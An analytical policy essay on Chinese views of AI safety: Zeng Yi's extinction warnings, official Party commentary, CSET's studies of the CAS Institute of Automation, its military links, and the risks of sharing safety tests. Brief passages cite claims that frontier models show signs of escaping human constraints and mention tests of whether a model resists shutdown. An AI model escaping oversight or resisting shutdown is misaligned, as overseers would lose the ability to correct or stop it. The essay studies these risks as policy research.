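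Singer and colleagues took the April 2025 session as a hint that CnAISDA's members might be influencing the leadership. The timing only weakly supports this. The Third Plenum had already put AI safety among threats to public safety in 2024. A revised national emergency plan, which lists AI safety with animal epidemics and financial anomalies as risks to monitor, came out two weeks after the Paris launch, too soon for the launch to have shaped it. Any government plans monitoring, warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics, so the Politburo seems to have been extending its disaster policy to AI. When Zeng's committee at the World Internet Conference proposed early warning and emergency response later in 2025, it may have been following the leadership.

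CAS is more likely to have influenced the line about human control. It first appeared two years before Xi used it, in the norms of a committee that Xue Lan chaired and Zeng sits on. Carnegie doesn't say what Zeng contributed.

Official texts also differ from Zeng on how hard AI is to control. An official gloss on Xi's July 2026 speech, *Xi Jinping Answers the Questions of the AI Age with Three Metaphors*, explains his image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Markets and incentives supply the speed, and laws and ethical codes are the reins. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a similar confidence that if an AI went rogue, Beijing might simply shut it down, black out the internet and round up those responsible. Zeng argues that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. An official can disagree with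 him about that and still take loss of control seriously.

Distrust of the people giving the warnings also complicates Chinese views of risk. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slowing down. The Chinese government made no statement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China. The foreign ministry replied within days and called the essay "fearmongering." *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) argues that officials were responding mostly to what Amodei had written about China, and the government's silence after the earlier warnings supports this interpretation.

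State media coverage is consistent with this. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published two days earlier in the same newspaper, took it for granted that AI's risks were real and that no winner of the race could escape them. Some influential Chinese policy experts privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried and interested in a slowdown as one possible response. Sheehan and Zhuang call the general mood sceptical, which leaves more room for negotiation than outright rejection would.

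Two months after that quarrel, *Qiushi* printed the closest thing yet to an official endorsement of Zeng's warnings. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people don't expect and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

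Yang's essay shows that a party journal doesn't endorse everything it prints. But *Hongqi Wengao* presented that essay as one of three invited opinions, for readers' reference. *Qiushi* attached no such note to Qing Yuan's article, and repeated the warning almost word for word on its website on 27 November. That looks like endorsement by the journal, though not necessarily by the Politburo.

The remedies are much milder than the warning. A companion piece published the same day calls for firm safety limits and human control, but also for leaving industry room to experiment, and it doesn't propose slowing down. It suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate forecasting, public health and disaster relief.

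Adoption has made the least progress. Framework 2.0 isn't binding, and Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that control of political content had been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. The most concrete recent step was a September 2026 agreement between China and the United States to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, though neither country agreed to slow anything down (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

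Further steps may depend less on scientists' arguments than on how the leadership sees China's position. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how far ahead or behind China believed it was and on the state of its economy. If that pattern holds, a government that feels it is falling behind could keep publishing warnings about threats to human survival while doing little about them.

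## CSET on general AI, and the question of military links

CSET's analysts write about Zeng Yi and the Institute of Automation mainly as trying to build powerful AI, whereas Carnegie's researchers write about Zeng mainly as someone who warns about it. Five CSET studies published between 2020 and 2025 discuss CAS. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and Huey-Meei Chang worked on all of them. The studies repeatedly recommend that the US government set up a permanent programme to monitor foreign science from public sources. Evidence that China is serious about general AI (AI that can act competently across many unfamiliar tasks) strengthens the case for such a programme, so how the analysts found it deserves close attention.

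*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists "AI safety research (or announcements)" among the signs that a Chinese organisation might be making progress towards general AI. CSET therefore treats a CAS paper on controlling advanced AI, which Concordia would count as safety work, as a hint of capability. This is partly reasonable, because people often study how to control a system when they expect someone to build it. But CSET's studies were not meant to judge the quality of CAS's safety research.

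### Three studies, from 2020 to 2023

*China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), the earliest of the five, examined China's effort to combine AI with neuroscience. The analysts read a dozen papers by leading Chinese scientists, searched Chinese journals, profiled twenty prominent researchers and ran a survey. Five of the twenty, including Zeng, worked at the Institute of Automation. The first of the dozen papers was a 2016 review by Zeng and two colleagues, who wanted machines to reproduce human cognitive functions and "eventually reach and go beyond human-level intelligence." Zeng therefore endorsed the goal of superhuman AI seven years before he told the Security Council that it might cause human extinction.

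The analysts thought China was unlikely to reach general AI soon and found no sign of a breakthrough. They were also fairly hopeful about cooperation. Of the 49 Chinese scientists who completed the survey, 96% said the world needed international agreements to keep the next generation of AI safe. The analysts urged Washington to find Chinese scientists who shared this concern and could reach political leaders, a description that fits Zeng well.

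The survey provides limited evidence, though, because fewer than 6% of the nearly 850 scientists who received it answered, and those who did may have been unusually willing to talk to Americans. The analysts also reported that specialists in brain-inspired AI were less concerned about safety than other researchers, but the question asked how much concern there was in China, not how concerned respondents were themselves. That finding also rests on few responses, with eight of the 24 specialists reporting no concern, compared with three of the 25 others.

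The 2022 study described 30 research programmes in three lists of ten, one on conventional machine learning, one on brain-inspired AI, and one on brain-computer interfaces and brain-like chips. Hannas and colleagues chose the organisations for their standing, published research and declared aims. Only the Institute of Automation appears twice, under machine learning and brain-computer interfaces. Its first entry names Zeng as head of the institute's centre for brain-inspired intelligence. Xu Bo, the institute's director, called general AI a long-standing dream of the technology world. The study shows what these organisations said they wanted, but declared aims are weak evidence of progress, especially in a country whose government had made AI a funding priority.

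A year later, CSET looked for firmer evidence in the scientists' papers. The analysts listed a dozen topics they considered steps towards general AI, such as memory, reasoning and learning from few examples. They then collected 850 papers on these topics by scientists in China, mostly from 2018 to 2022. Authors from the Institute of Automation appeared on 152 papers, one fewer than Peking University. The CAS university in Beijing had 104 and the Institute of Computing Technology 36. Ten scientists had seven or more papers each, and five of them, including Zeng and Xu, worked at the Institute of Automation.

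It is clear from these numbers that the institute is a major centre for this kind of research, but they are less reliable as a ranking. Many scientists at CAS institutes also hold posts at its university, so one paper can count for both. CSET nevertheless added up the totals of the top five Beijing institutions and concluded that they accounted for 70% of the collection, which is too high if any paper was counted for more than one of them. The analysts had also searched for more papers by scientists they knew from earlier CSET work. This made those scientists more likely to come out near the top, but when they did, the analysts took it as further support for the earlier findings.

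### Critics of large language models

By 2025 the analysts' main worry was that the United States had committed to a single approach. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025), Hannas, Chang and colleagues collected statements by prominent Chinese scientists who doubted that large language models alone would lead to general AI. They then reviewed 63 papers and picked out 24 on the models' weaknesses. They argued that China might gain an advantage if language models stalled, because it was funding several approaches at once.

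This report names Zeng's laboratory and his ethics centre, and describes him as building a general AI platform from spiking neural networks. The artificial neurons in a spiking network send each other brief pulses, as brain cells do, instead of the numbers used in an ordinary network, and the timing of the pulses carries information. Researchers hope that such networks will need less power and less training data. Two of the 24 papers are Zeng's. One is about evolving the circuits of a spiking network, and the other is about giving a network a "theory of mind", the ability to model what others know or intend.

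Hannas and colleagues wrote that large language models had no core "reasoning engine" and that attempts to add one had not solved the problem. That argument has not held up well. Large models have since become very strong reasoners, so Zeng's approach now looks less like a shortcut the West has overlooked, though it could still matter for robots or wherever power is scarce. The report remains good evidence of what the Institute of Automation was trying to do, whether or not it was the best way to do it.

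### Wuhan

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), the second of the 2025 reports, is the most alarming of the five. According to its summary, the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Peking University consortium are filling Wuhan with embodied AI that carries the Communist Party's "pre-defined values". Embodied AI learns by acting in a real or simulated environment. The summary describes the aim as supervising society while the AI grows more intelligent, and then extending the system to the rest of China.

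The body of the report describes two projects with different owners. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a platform for general AI to serve the city's industry, science and commerce. The institute also leads a research centre there, Wuhan AI Research, and helped develop Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles data such as text, images and sound. The model runs at a computing centre that reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024.

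The other project is a "social simulator", which models the behaviour of a city's people so that officials can test policies and receive early warnings. It comes from a Wuhan institute that Peking University set up in November 2022. The institute's chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is not part of CAS. Zhu proposed the theory that values should drive an AI's learning. In his system, values are built-in guidelines that lead an AI to explore and act, and they include "social value" and "group value".

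Hannas and colleagues write that the two efforts came together at a forum in October 2024, but the Peking University side hosted it, and they describe no shared software, data or staff. The Institute of Automation helped build Wuhan's industrial AI platform, but the evidence that it built Party values into anything is therefore weak. Even for Zhu's project, "Party values" is partly CSET's interpretation. That interpretation is reasonable for a tool of social governance in a one-party state, but Zhu's published categories are much more general.

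The report doesn't mention Zeng or his laboratory. It quotes the stated goal of the institute's Zidong Taichu centre, to build AI infrastructure that is "interpretable, trustworthy, and evolvable". The analysts single out "evolvable" as a key term but don't discuss "interpretable" or "trustworthy", which a safety researcher would have asked about.

### Building what one warns about

The Institute of Automation pursued general AI while its best-known scientist, Zeng, warned that advanced AI could lead to extinction. Hannas and colleagues remarked in 2022 that one would expect a prominent safety advocate like Zeng to oppose general AI, but he had publicly supported it.

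Zeng argued at the time that even a narrow system carries risk, because it will probably meet situations its designers did not foresee, and that some general ability might help it adapt. This is plausible for a delivery robot facing a blocked road, for example. It is less convincing for the dangers Zeng himself talks about, since a more general system can also do more damage when its goals are wrong.

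His more ambitious reply is that a brain-like design could give AI moral understanding. The January 2025 report quotes him as saying that people can create AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans" only by mirroring the brain's structure and the mechanisms of evolution. In his July 2026 talk, he set out a route from a sense of self through perspective-taking and empathy to moral judgement.

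There is decent evidence that the problem he wants to solve is real. Hannas and colleagues cite a study that gave several language models the same ethical dilemmas in different languages. The answers varied between models, and even within one model when the language changed. Training a model to avoid particular bad answers doesn't guarantee that it has learned a principle.

There is much less evidence for Zeng's solution. The theory-of-mind paper reported that the ability improved both cooperation and competition among artificial agents. That supports the step from modelling oneself to modelling others, but it also makes the next step doubtful, because understanding what someone wants is as useful for beating or deceiving them as for helping them. People have the architecture Zeng wants to copy, and they produced all 176 types of bad behaviour in his team's catalogue. Success at human level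 also wouldn't show what would happen in a system that goes beyond it, and such a system was the goal of the 2016 paper.

This means that Zeng's warnings are not evidence of restraint at the institute where he worked. It does not make him insincere, since many people at Western AI companies also believe that AI is dangerous and that they should be the ones to build it.

### Military links, institute by institute

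CSET's five studies are a poor guide to CAS's defence work because CSET was mostly looking for other things. It left military questions to other publications in the 2022 study. For the 2023 study, it excluded many papers on military applications, and others on face and gait recognition, because the technology was old. A count of general AI papers therefore gives almost no indication of how much military research the institute does.

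The clearest official evidence is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. The department lists CAS bodies individually. In December 2022 it added the Institute of Computing Technology, which houses the CAS Key Laboratory of AI Safety, in a group of AI chip developers and sellers. The department said that those in the group belonged to, or had close ties with, government organisations supporting the Chinese military and defence industry. In May 2024 it added the University of Science and Technology of China for acquiring American items to advance quantum technology with military uses.

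Neither notice covers the Institute of Automation, and CSET's studies mention no separate listing for it. That is only modest reassurance, because the department adds organisations several times a year and a listing depends on what American officials know and choose to act on.

Research by the Institute of Automation (CASIA) itself provides better evidence of military work there. In 2017 its wargaming program, CASIA-Prophet, beat human players in a Chinese contest. Such a program commands simulated forces against an opponent, which is of obvious interest to an army, but the contest alone doesn't show who paid for the work or whether the army used it.

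The institute also shares a senior scientist with the military. CSET found in 2023 that Wang Feiyue, one of the ten most prolific authors in its collection, held high posts at both the Institute of Automation and the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that has been on the Entity List since 2015. Someone in that position can bring ideas and students from one institution to the other, but CSET doesn't identify a joint project.

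Other connections are weaker. The computing centre that runs Zidong Taichu is next to a supercomputing centre whose customers include national defence, but Hannas and colleagues don't report that the model itself has military users. The 2020 study noted that the institute ranked in the top ten of an international challenge to trace nerve cells through stacks of brain images. It suggested that similar methods could help analyse satellite and surveillance data, but that is true of much computer vision research.

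| CAS body | Link | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Computing Technology | Entity List, December 2022 | Listing |
| University of Science and Technology of China | Entity List, May 2024 | Listing |
| Institute of Automation | Wargaming program, 2017 | Research of direct military interest; customer unknown |
| Institute of Automation | Wang Feiyue's post at a military university | Shared affiliation |
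| Institute of Automation | Zidong Taichu's location beside a centre serving defence | Inference |
| Institute of Automation | Brain-image methods that might suit satellite images | Inference |

The table lists no contracts with the army and no papers co-written with military researchers. The links to the Institute of Automation also don't involve Zeng's laboratory. But the army is interested in the field. Hannas and colleagues cite scholars at its Academy of Military Science who called in 2018 for more research on using general AI in weapons. The army will presumably want brain-inspired AI if it works, regardless of what its inventors intended.

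Zeng's own public work on military AI has focused on limiting it. He founded the Defense AI and Arms Control Network, and in his 2023 speech to the Security Council he argued that people must always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. Nuclear decisions are a good place to start setting limits, since no government gains much from giving them to a machine. But his network can't bind the military, and there is no sign that his position affected defence research elsewhere in the institute.

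### Sharing tests and sharing models

Foreign researchers therefore have to decide whether working with CAS on safety could help the Chinese military. CSET's analysts, who take a fairly hard line on China, welcomed outreach to Chinese scientists on shared concerns including AI safety, but warned against agreements that rest on trust and can't be verified. The 2022 study was more pessimistic about verification, describing China as unlikely to allow direct inspections of its AI infrastructure.

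Much depends on what the two sides share. An evaluation method tests what a model does, such as whether it will resist being shut down or help a user make a weapon. ForesightSafety Bench is already public, and foreign teams publish similar tests. Comparing methods would help each side understand the other's results, and an early-warning system of the kind Zeng's committee proposed would be hard to run without such comparisons.

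A good test still has some military value. Armies want AI that behaves predictably, and a method for finding failures helps them get it. Detailed questions about biological or cyber weapons can also show a developer which dangerous skills to train. Researchers can reduce that risk by sharing scoring rules and overall results while keeping the hazardous questions private. Helping armies make their AI more reliable is harder to avoid, but it may not be wholly bad, since unreliable military AI endangers everyone, including the other side.

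Joint research on the models themselves is riskier. CSET expected China's work on cognitive AI to improve its robots, speed up its decisions and strengthen its influence operations. A more efficient spiking network would be useful in a drone as well as in a care robot, and neither partner could control who used the design once it was public.

Zeng wants safety to come from the AI's architecture, so a partner who helped with safety would also be helping to design the AI. By contrast, someone who supervises a model from outside can share the supervision method without sharing the model. Building safety into the architecture is the most distinctive part of Zeng's programme, and also the part where cooperation carries the most military risk.

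Refusing all contact would not deny China much, though. Only 66 of the 850 papers in the 2023 collection had an author with an American affiliation, and CSET concluded that foreign contributions supported the research without driving it. The United States would also lose some of the insight into Chinese laboratories that CSET's analysts have spent years trying to improve. The case for working with CAS on openly published tests is fairly strong, but the case for joint work on brain-inspired models is much weaker, at least while nobody outside can tell which of the institute's projects serve the army.
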